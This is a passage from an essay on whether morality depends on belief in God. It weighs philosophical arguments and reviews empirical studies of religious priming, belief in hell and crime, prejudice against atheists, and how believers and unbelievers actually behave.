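The cyclist can play that part, since she is someone other than the witness. A van ran a red light and broke her hip, and he is the only person who can say so. A realist can say that her claim on him holds whatever anyone thinks, while a constructivist can say that it follows from things he already values, such as courts that deal honestly with him and his family. Neither has to assume that anyone else was watching. On Sharon Street's view, a witness without such values might have no reason to tell the truth. But a believer has much the same difficulty with a witness who doesn't care what God thinks of him, unless the believer goes back to threatening him with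 punishment.

Sen's own answer is secular. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) argues that living in a society gives people reasons to consider others' goals, and that people can also follow rules that go beyond pursuing any goals of their own. In one of his examples, a passenger in a window seat on a plane is enjoying the sunshine when his neighbour asks him to lower the blind so that the neighbour can see his computer game. The passenger thinks the game is a waste of time and hasn't made it one of his own goals, but he lowers the blind because he thinks his neighbour is entitled to some say.

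In an interview with High Profiles, Sen went further and called an inability to think beyond self-interest "basically an intellectual failing". This claim is harder to defend, because arguments that egoists must be making a mistake have not been very successful.

In an English diplomat's account of the Ottoman Empire, Bayle had found an atheist who gave up much more than an income for his commitment. The authorities in Constantinople condemned a learned man named Mahomet Effendi to death for denying the existence of God. He could have saved himself by recanting, but he refused, saying that although he expected no reward, the love of truth obliged him to die for it. The story is second-hand and may have been embellished, but such conduct is possible, and Locke's view implies that it shouldn't be. A believer might reply that Effendi was treating truth as sacred, which his atheism couldn't justify.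 That reply concerns the grounds for his commitment, but he plainly had the commitment.

### Reminders of God and gifts to strangers

Psychologists can test whether the thought of God makes people behave better. The best-known attempt is Shariff and Norenzayan's *God Is Watching You* (2007). They gave 50 students in Vancouver ten one-dollar coins each, in private rooms, and told them to keep as many as they liked and leave the rest for a stranger who would never learn who they were. Half the students had first unscrambled ten short sentences, five of which contained one of the words "spirit", "divine", "God", "sacred" or "prophet". These students left $4.22 on average, compared with $1.84 for the others.

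A second study, with 75 people from the wider city, gave a similar result. People who unscrambled neutral sentences left $2.56, and those who saw the religious words left $4.56. A third group saw the words "civic", "jury", "court", "police" and "contract", and left $4.44. So a reminder of secular institutions seemed to work almost as well as a reminder of God. The religious words affected atheists in the first study but not in the second, which used a stricter definition of an atheist.

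Shariff and Norenzayan suggested that the words might make people feel watched. They also admitted that the words might simply bring generosity to mind, in which case the extra coins had nothing to do with fear.

The finding became famous, but other researchers later had trouble repeating it. FORRT's online database of replications lists two attempts to repeat *God Is Watching You*, and both failed. In the larger one, Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough tested 650 people. Those who saw the religious words gave $4.28, compared with $4.49 for those who saw neutral words. Shariff and Norenzayan replied that the participants were already so generous that there was little selfishness left to reduce.

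Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough took up that objection in *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (2018). They registered their predictions in advance and ran two experiments online, where people were more certain of being anonymous. Of the 1,909 people who took part, the researchers excluded about a fifth, mostly for not doing the tasks properly. In the first experiment people could give away some of a dollar, and in the second they could also take money from the other person. Baseline giving was now low, at about 27 cents in the first experiment, so there was plenty of room for it to rise. The scrambled religious words still made no difference to giving, even among religious people.

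Some of the participants had instead spent five minutes writing about God and their religion. In the two experiments combined, this writing seemed to make religious people slightly more generous and had no clear effect on anyone else. Billingsley and colleagues also asked Christians how angry and punishing they thought God was. If fear explained the effect, those who saw God as more punishing should have responded more strongly, but neither experiment supported this prediction.

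Combining all the published studies hasn't resolved the dispute. Van Elk, Matzke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications*, reanalysed 92 experiments on religious reminders, 25 of which measured helpful or generous behaviour. The small studies tended to find big effects and the large studies found effects near zero, which is what one would expect if researchers hadn't published small studies with disappointing results. One method of correcting for this showed no effect, while another gave very strong evidence for a real one. Van Elk and colleagues concluded that only large experiments registered in advance could decide the matter.

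The largest such project so far, *Thinking About God Encourages Prosociality Toward Religious Outgroups* (Pasek, Shackleford and colleagues, 2023), ran eight experiments with 4,753 Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Jews in the United States, Fiji, Israel and the West Bank. Shariff and Norenzayan were both on the team. Participants divided money between themselves and strangers, first after thinking carefully and then after thinking about God. They gave 11% more after thinking about God, an increase equal to about 4% of the money at stake, and the increase was as large for strangers of another religion as for strangers of their own. *Thinking about God encourages intergroup prosociality even when conflict is salient*, by Pasek, Lehner and colleagues, tested whether conflict between groups weakens the effect, with 324 Christians and 280 Hindus in Fiji, and found that thinking about God still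 encouraged prosociality between groups.

The main weakness of the eight experiments is that the rounds about God always came last, because the researchers doubted anyone could stop thinking about God once they had started. Some of the increase might therefore come from playing repeatedly. Participants who were told to think about God and then given money to share could also guess what the researcher hoped to see.

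Hidden religious words probably have no effect. An open reminder of God seems to make believers a little more generous, but nobody has shown that fear is the reason. Almost all participants in the eight experiments believed in a God who punishes bad behaviour, but they also believed that he rewards good behaviour and cares how people treat one another. The result for "police" and "jury" deserves no more confidence than the result for religious words, because it came from the same design, with 25 people in each group.

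*In their God we trust* (Pasek, Vishkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that people put more trust in someone who thinks about God, even when that person belongs to a different religion. Locke may have been right that belief in God makes a person's word easier to accept, whether or not it makes that word more reliable.

### Hell, heaven and crime

If fear of punishment matters, countries where more people believe in hell might have less crime. Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012), in *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*, tested this with surveys of 143,197 people in 67 countries and United Nations figures for ten kinds of crime. Belief in hell was associated with lower crime rates and belief in heaven with higher ones. Both associations held after they controlled for 13 other factors, including income, inequality, imprisonment and church attendance.

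With belief in heaven held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in belief in hell went with a fall of nearly two standard deviations in crime. That effect looks enormous, but few countries differ in that way, because the two beliefs usually rise and fall together. The result reflects the gap between them. In some countries nearly everyone who believes in heaven also believes in hell, while in others up to 40% more of the population believe in heaven than in hell. Crime was higher where the gap was wider, and the gap alone accounted for 54% of the variation in crime between countries.

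The crime figures are a bigger problem. They put Sweden and Norway on a par with South Africa, as Patheos' *Does belief in a compassionate god increase murder rates?* (2012) pointed out. This is probably because countries define assault and rape differently, and victims in some countries are more willing to go to the police. Homicide is much harder to miss, but once the other factors were included, its link with belief in hell was too weak to rely on by Shariff and Rhemtulla's own standard. The links that met their standard were for assault, rape, theft and drug crime, which police record least consistently.

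The study also compares countries, so it can't show whether the people who believe in hell are the ones who obey the law. A country that teaches its children about hell might also have strict parents and inquisitive neighbours, and these could explain its lower crime. In the University of Oregon's *Belief in hell, according to international data, is associated with reduced crime*, Shariff said that the data are only correlational and called for caution about the conclusions.

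An experiment that Shariff and Rhemtulla describe comes closer to showing cause and effect. Christians spent ten minutes writing about a forgiving God, a punishing God, a forgiving person, a punishing person or something neutral. They then marked their own word puzzles in private and paid themselves for the right answers. Those who wrote about a forgiving God took nearly two dollars too much, while the punishing-God group and both groups who wrote about people took less than fifty cents too much. Writing about a punishing God made no measurable difference, because the neutral group hardly cheated. Adeimantus would have expected the forgiving God's effect, since people who behave well because of a penalty lose their reason to do so when they are offered a way to cancel it.

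Saleam and Moustafa (2016) reviewed this research in *The Influence of Divine Rewards and Punishments on Religious Prosociality* and concluded that belief in heaven and hell may play a significant part in making religious people helpful. The people in Lang's 15-society study who believed in a punishing god were also fairer to distant fellow believers. But the experiments by Billingsley and colleagues count against the idea, so the evidence is mixed. Fear also has a drawback even where it works, since *The Emotional Toll of Hell* presents evidence from cross-country comparisons and experiments that believing in hell makes people less happy.

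### What a fine can teach

Sanctions can also backfire. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait if parents didn't collect their children by four in the afternoon. For four weeks the researchers only counted the late parents. Then six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, roughly three dollars, for anyone more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks the number of late parents at those centres about doubled, while it hardly changed at the four centres without a fine. The six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but their parents kept coming late as often as they had while it was in force.

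Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have learned from the fine that ten shekels was the worst the centre would do to them. Or the fine may have changed what being late meant. Before the fine, a late parent was imposing on a teacher who stayed behind out of kindness. Once there was a fine, the parent seemed to be buying half an hour of child care at a reasonable price, and the extra time still seemed like something one could buy after the fine was removed.

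The fine was small, the offence was minor, and only a handful of centres were involved. A fine of 500 shekels would probably have got every parent there by four, but only because of the money. They would have had no more consideration for the teacher than before. Religious penalties can also turn into prices. Martin Luther complained in 1517 that people who bought indulgences, which the Church offered as relief from the penalties for sin, thought they were safe and had no need to repent.

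### Religion from pressure and from conviction

Believers differ in how they hold their religion, much as the witness who fears a penalty differs from the witness who is committed. Richard Ryan, Scott Rigby and Kristi King studied this difference in *Two Types of Religious Internalization and Their Relations to Religious Orientations and Mental Health* (1993). They thought that internalization, the process by which a person takes on a value from other people, can stop halfway. In what they call introjection, she has accepted the rule but still follows it under pressure, to avoid guilt or disapproval. In identification, she has come to see the value as her own. One Christian might pray because she believes God will disapprove of her if she doesn't, and another because she finds it meaningful.

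Several groups of Christians, including students and young evangelicals, answered questionnaires about their religion and mental health. Identification, which means practising a religion because one values it, tended to go with better mental health. Introjection, which means practising it out of guilt or a need for approval, tended to go with worse. The study can't show which came first, since anxious people may be more likely to feel their religion as pressure. It also measured how people felt, not whether they would tell the truth. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that religion motivates people mainly through fear, because some of these believers clearly weren't frightened.

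Locke himself argued in the same *Letter* that prison and torture can't change what a person believes, and that God has no use for worship without belief. He might have asked whether the threat of hell does any better at making a person inwardly honest. It could keep the print-shop owner from lying, and the cyclist would be glad of that whatever his reason, but it would not make him care about her.

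Many believers have said much the same. The First Letter of John says that perfect love drives out fear, because fear has to do with punishment. In the Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic teaching, Antigonus of Sokho tells people not to be like servants who serve their master for the sake of a reward. According to a famous story, the eighth-century Muslim mystic Rabia of Basra walked through the streets carrying a torch and a bucket of water. She wanted to burn down paradise and put out the fires of hell, so that people would love God without hoping for reward or fearing punishment.

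Other believers give fear a limited role. In 1551 the Catholic bishops at the Council of Trent taught that sorrow for sin is imperfect when it comes from fear of hell, but that it is still a gift from God and can prepare a person for something better. Parents often have a similar hope when they punish a child for lying. They would be disappointed if, at thirty, she told the truth only when she thought they might catch her in a lie.

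## How religious and nonreligious people behave

Pierre Bayle had to imagine his society of atheists, but today only a third of adults in Sweden say they believe in God. Researchers there and elsewhere can compare how believers and unbelievers act.

How people behave can show whether they need to believe in God to make real sacrifices to help others, but not whether morality must be grounded in God.

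Averages are also less decisive than they look. Religion could make some people kinder even if plenty of others are kind without it.

### What people expect of atheists

Many people expect unbelievers to be less moral. Evans (2026), in *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it’s necessary*, reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked adults in 25 countries whether a person has to believe in God to be moral and have good values. The share who said yes was 99% in Indonesia, 85% in India, 31% in the United States and 10% in Sweden. The American share was 58% in a 2002 telephone survey. Germany's share fell from 37% to 21% in three years, while India's has risen by 15 points since 2013.

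Countries with more believers usually have more people who think belief in God is necessary for morality, but people can believe in God without thinking so. In Poland, 83% of adults said in 2024 that they believed in God, and a year later only 16% said that morality required it.

People's first reactions may differ from what they tell a pollster. For *Global evidence of extreme intuitive moral prejudice against atheists* (2017), Gervais, Xygalatas and colleagues gave 3,256 people in 13 countries a puzzle about a man who tortured animals as a boy and grew up to murder five homeless people. Some participants had to say whether he was more likely to be a teacher, or a teacher who doesn't believe in gods. "A teacher" has to be the better answer, because every unbelieving teacher is a teacher, but people often miss this when the longer description fits their idea of the man. About 58% made the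 mistake. Among those whose longer description was "a teacher who is a religious believer", about 30% did. Finns were almost equally likely to make either mistake, and the evidence for a difference in New Zealand was weak.

Even atheists seemed to share the prejudice. In a separate analysis of the 553 participants who rated their belief in God at zero, 61% made the mistake about the unbelieving teacher and 50% about the believing one.

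Colin Holbrook and his colleagues later used a similar puzzle that described a very helpful man. According to UC Merced, Americans were nearly 20 times more likely to guess that he believed in God than that he was an atheist. This bias was much stronger than the one linking atheists with evil. So people may be suspicious of atheists mainly because they picture good people as religious.

These facts about opinion don't show how atheists behave. But they are a reason to be careful with some of the research on conduct, since someone who describes a religious friend as kind may partly be repeating a stereotype.

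### Describing oneself and being observed

The largest summary of that research is *Religiosity predicts prosociality, especially when measured by self-report* (2024), in which Kelly, Kramer and Shariff combined 237 samples totalling 811,663 people. Prosocial behaviour helps others, and they treated harmful behaviour as its opposite. Religious people were slightly more prosocial, with an overall correlation of .13. The correlation was .15 when people reported on themselves, but only .06 when researchers measured what they did. An earlier, much smaller version of the analysis, *A meta-analysis of religious prosociality*, found .15 for self-reports and .04 for measured behaviour.

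These correlations are small. Suppose we divide a population into a more religious half and a less religious half. If religion were unrelated to helpfulness, 50% of the more religious half would also be in the more helpful half. With a correlation of .15 the figure would be about 55%, and with .06 about 52%. So knowing that the nurse goes to Mass would barely help us predict whether she will stay with the dying man.

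Kelly and colleagues discuss three explanations for the gap between self-reports and measured behaviour. The one most favourable to religious people is that experiments miss much of the good they do. A typical experiment gives someone a few dollars and one chance to share them with a stranger. It doesn't measure the help given by a woman who has taken soup to a sick parishioner every Friday for ten years. Any single act is also a poor guide to a person's character, so religiosity would probably correlate less with measured behaviour than with self-reports even if everybody described themselves accurately.

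Religious people may also flatter themselves. Gebauer and Sedikides (2017) tested this partly by measuring how much people overstated their knowledge. Relative to unbelievers, Christians overrated themselves most on subjects central to Christians' self-image, including kindness to others.

The remaining explanation is that some people like to look good in every way, so they describe themselves as both helpful and religious. This should happen mostly where people admire religion. But Gebauer and Sedikides found that Christians overrated themselves in both more and less religious countries, so the wish to seem religious is probably not the whole explanation.

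One way to avoid self-flattery is to ask people's acquaintances. In *Prosocial Behavior and Religion*, Saroglou, Pichon and colleagues used peer ratings and other indirect measures, and argued that religion's effect on helpfulness is limited but isn't self-delusion. They may be right, but the peers presumably knew who was religious, and Holbrook's results suggest how that could have influenced their ratings.

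When strangers share money in experiments, the difference nearly disappears. *Divine Prosociality* combined 39 such experiments and found believers only marginally more generous. *The origin and evolution of religious prosociality* (Norenzayan and Shariff, 2008) concluded that religious people behave more helpfully mainly when their reputation is at stake. Bayle similarly thought that love of praise kept both Christians and atheists in order.

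For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues repeatedly contacted 1,252 adults during their daily lives and asked about recent moral and immoral acts. The participants lived in the United States and Canada, and reported deeds they had witnessed or heard about as well as their own, according to Live Science's *Religion Doesn't Make People More Moral, Study Finds*. Religious and nonreligious people did not differ in how often they reported doing good or bad things, or in the quality of those acts.

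These are also self-reports, but people find it harder to flatter themselves about the last hour than about their general character, which may be why the religious advantage disappeared. Participants also decided for themselves what counted as immoral, so those with stricter standards might have reported more immoral acts. A study of this size could easily have missed a difference as small as the one Kelly and colleagues found in measured behaviour.

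### Different ideas of what is moral

Tests of helpfulness measure only part of what many believers mean by morality. *The amoral atheist* (Ståhl, 2021) therefore compared people's values in two studies of 429 Americans and two larger ones of 4,193 Americans and Swedes. The questionnaire separated values that protect individuals, such as care and fairness, from values that hold a group together, such as loyalty, respect for authority and a sense of the sacred.

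Unbelievers in both countries cared considerably less than believers about the values that bind groups. In the first of the larger studies, belief in God accounted for about 12.5% of the differences between people on those values, but less than 1% of the differences on care and fairness. In the two American studies, less religious people were no more likely than others to say they would act unethically to get ahead.

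Whether this makes unbelievers' morality thinner depends on how much loyalty and obedience are worth. Huck Finn would have been a better person if his conscience had included less respect for authority. But a neighbourhood where people feel no loyalty to their neighbours might be a bad place to grow old.

Ståhl found that unbelievers were more willing to say that acts such as treason, killing or torture are permissible when they do more good than harm, though the difference was modest, at about 3.5%. A religious critic could say that unbelievers are therefore less committed to their principles and would give them up for a large enough benefit. However, the list of acts also included abortion, on which many churches have a definite teaching. And people who would permit torture to save a city may still refuse to lie in court for a third of their income.

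### Believing and belonging

"Religious" can mean believing in God, belonging to a church or going to services, and many people do only one or two of these. In Ståhl's first study of Americans and Swedes, half the Swedes called themselves Christians, but only 38% believed in God. In the second, nearly half the Americans said there was no God, but only about 17% called themselves atheists.

A survey that sorts people by affiliation will count some unbelievers as Christians. Its "no religion" category will combine convinced atheists with people who believe in God but have no church, and with people who have never thought much about religion. If the survey finds that the unaffiliated volunteer less, that might be because they belong to fewer groups of any kind.

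Going to religious services does seem to matter for generosity. Discover's *Religious attendance = more generosity* describes Gallup surveys in 145 countries, which asked whether people had given money, volunteered or helped a stranger in the past month. Those who had been to a service in the past week reported more generosity than members of the same religion who hadn't. So did people with no religion who had gone to a service.

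Ståhl cites a review by Bekkers and Wiepking, which concluded that religious people give more to charity overall. Churchgoers may give more partly because more people ask them to. But in controlled experiments where people gave privately and to secular causes, researchers generally found no link between religiosity and giving.

It could also be that generous people are more likely to go to church in the first place. To test this, researchers can follow the same people for years and see what happens when their attendance changes. Aksoy and Wiertz did this in *The impact of religious involvement on trust, volunteering, and perceived cooperativeness* (2024), using two British surveys of about 26,000 and 80,000 people. They found that attending more often made people more trusting and more likely to volunteer, while other kinds of religious involvement had weaker effects. The benefit was mostly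 confined to Anglicans and other Protestants, and was weak or absent among Catholics, Hindus and people with no affiliation. That would be odd if belief in God caused the benefit, since Catholics and Hindus believe in God too.

Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists use cutting-edge analysis to determine whether church attendance really boosts charitable* that Joseph Bulbulia and his colleagues used a similar approach with 33,198 New Zealanders. They estimated that if every adult in the country attended services at least four times a month, donations would rise by about NZ$2.4 billion, or 4% of the government's budget. If nobody attended, donations would not reliably fall in the short term, probably because so few people go now. Simple correlations greatly exaggerated the effect of attendance. Some of the extra money would go to churches, which are registered as charities and make up about 40%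 of the country's charitable sector.

*Who Benefits from Religious Attendance* (Bulbulia, 2025) reports results for 46,377 New Zealanders over six years. People who started attending gave slightly more, and people who stopped showed a larger drop in cooperation. Methods like these can't rule out every other cause. A man who develops a bad back, for example, may give up both church and volunteering in the same month.

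Belonging to a congregation probably makes some people a little more generous, and belief without a congregation probably has less effect. A secular group that met every week and kept asking its members to help might have a similar effect, but most unbelievers don't belong to one.

### Rescuers and moral exemplars

Few people in these studies gave up much. Samuel Oliner, a sociologist, survived the Holocaust as a boy in Poland because a Catholic woman helped him. He and Pearl Oliner later studied people like her in *The Altruistic Personality* (1988). According to Kirkus Reviews, they interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews, 150 survivors, and 126 people who had done little or nothing. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, had confirmed the rescuers' stories. The Oliners matched the nonrescuers to the rescuers by age, sex, education and where they had lived during the war.

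In Samuel and Pearl Oliner's study of people who did and didn't rescue Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe, the two groups didn't differ significantly in their religious identification, their religious education, or how religious they or their parents were. The rescuers more often came from close families whose parents had taught them that they must help others. Roughly half of the rescuers said they acted because a person or group they respected, sometimes a church, expected it of them. More than a third cited compassion, and only about a tenth cited abstract principles. With just 126 nonrescuers, though, the study could easily have missed a religious difference of less than ten percentage points.

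In a later book, *Saving the Forsaken*, Pearl Oliner (2008) returned to the interviews to compare more than 500 very religious, moderately religious and irreligious people from Christian backgrounds. According to the review in Commonweal, the moderately religious were less likely to have helped than either the very religious or the firmly irreligious. If strong conviction of either kind makes people braver, a single correlation between religiosity and good conduct will hide the effect, because the two ends of the scale cancel out.

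The way the study found rescuers may have distorted these results. Yad Vashem relies heavily on testimony from the people who were saved, so the study may have missed rescuers whom the Germans caught along with the people they were hiding. The other rescuers had to live into the 1980s, agree to an interview, and remember what they had believed forty years earlier.

People also needed an opportunity to help. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the Oliners' data and found that people were much more likely to help if somebody had asked them directly. A priest or a known churchgoer might have received more of these requests, much as churchgoers now receive more requests for money.

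Robert Braun's research on the Netherlands avoids some of these problems because it uses records of nearly all Dutch Jews to examine who escaped deportation. Jews were more likely to escape if they lived near a church of the local religious minority, whether Catholic in a Protestant area or Protestant in a Catholic one, so the same faith was associated with more rescue in some towns than in others. Braun thinks members of a minority could sympathize more easily with another threatened minority and had the close, private networks needed to hide people.

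Anne Colby and William Damon reached a different result about religion in *Some Do Care* (1992). They asked a panel of scholars and religious leaders to agree on criteria for a moral exemplar, which included a long commitment to moral ideals, a willingness to risk one's own interests, and humility. The panel then nominated Americans who met the criteria, and Colby and Damon interviewed 23 of them. One was Suzie Valadez, who spent decades feeding people living around the garbage dump in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. Nearly 80% of the exemplars said that their moral commitments came from their religious faith, although faith was not one of the criteria. About half of them reasoned at Kohlberg's conventional stages, so their exemplary conduct didn't depend on an unusual theory of justice.

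Colby and Damon had no comparison group, and about nine in ten Americans named a religion at the time. The 80% figure is therefore less striking than it sounds, though crediting faith with one's whole moral life goes further than naming a religion. The panel could also nominate only people they had heard of, so they were more likely to name a woman who runs a mission, with supporters and a newsletter, than one who has quietly looked after her neighbour's disabled son for twenty years. Someone raised in a church may also describe her commitments in religious language even if she would have had them anyway.

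Neither study can show what proportion of exceptionally good people are religious. But some of the rescuers were firmly irreligious, and they risked execution for people who could seldom repay them. A few such cases are enough to refute the claim that nobody can make great sacrifices for others without God, though they can't show that such sacrifices are equally easy for everyone.

### Living on inherited capital

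A religious critic can accept all of this and reply that unbelievers owe their goodness to religion. On this view, secular people rely on habits and convictions that generations of believers built up, and will eventually lose them. The German legal scholar Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde made a related point about politics in the 1960s, when he wrote that the liberal, secular state depends on conditions it cannot itself guarantee. The critic's claim is more useful to researchers than Nietzsche's complaint about George Eliot, because it predicts that unbelievers' conduct will get worse over time.

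Some evidence suggests that past exposure to religion has lasting effects. In 2021 Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues reported that, among 31,604 New Zealanders, people who had given up their religion were still relatively likely to volunteer. Ståhl asked people how much visible religious commitment, such as regular worship and personal sacrifice, they had seen in the community where they grew up. Those who had seen less cared less about loyalty, authority and the sacred. Once he accounted for this exposure and for how dangerous people thought the world was, belief in God explained only about 3% of the differences in those values.

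But the critic is presumably worried mainly about kindness and honesty, where the evidence supports him less. For generations, few Swedes have gone to church regularly, yet Ståhl found that they valued care and fairness only very slightly less than Americans did. In 2019 Alain Cohn and his colleagues reported handing in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other places in 40 countries. Staff in Switzerland and Scandinavia were among the most likely to contact the owner. Those in Poland and the Czech Republic were not far behind, although Poland is one of the most religious countries in Europe and the Czech Republic one of the least.

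The critic can answer that all these countries were Christian for centuries, and that China, which was not, came last. Wealth, trust in the police and how much people use email could also explain that ranking. Comparisons between countries are too crude to settle the matter.

A better test would compare unbelievers whose parents were religious with unbelievers whose parents and grandparents were not, in the same towns and at similar incomes, and measure what they do as well as what they say about themselves. If the critic is right, the unbelievers whose families gave up religion longest ago should behave worst. Researchers could also compare eastern and western Germany. The socialist government in the East pushed religion out of public life for forty years, and many families there have now been secular for several generations, while more families in the West kept a connection to a church.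 But the East German government also recruited people to inform on their neighbours, so if easterners turned out to be less trusting, atheism would not be the only possible explanation.

The critic may instead mean that unbelievers depend on the believers around them today, who run many of the food banks and hospices. Researchers could test that by following towns where the churches have closed to see whether anyone else takes over the work and whether people who never went to church start to help less.

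A critic who holds either version needs to say in advance how long the capital should last, so that evidence could count against him. Otherwise, if unbelievers are still behaving well after three generations, he can say that the capital was larger than he thought, or that it came from the culture and not the family.
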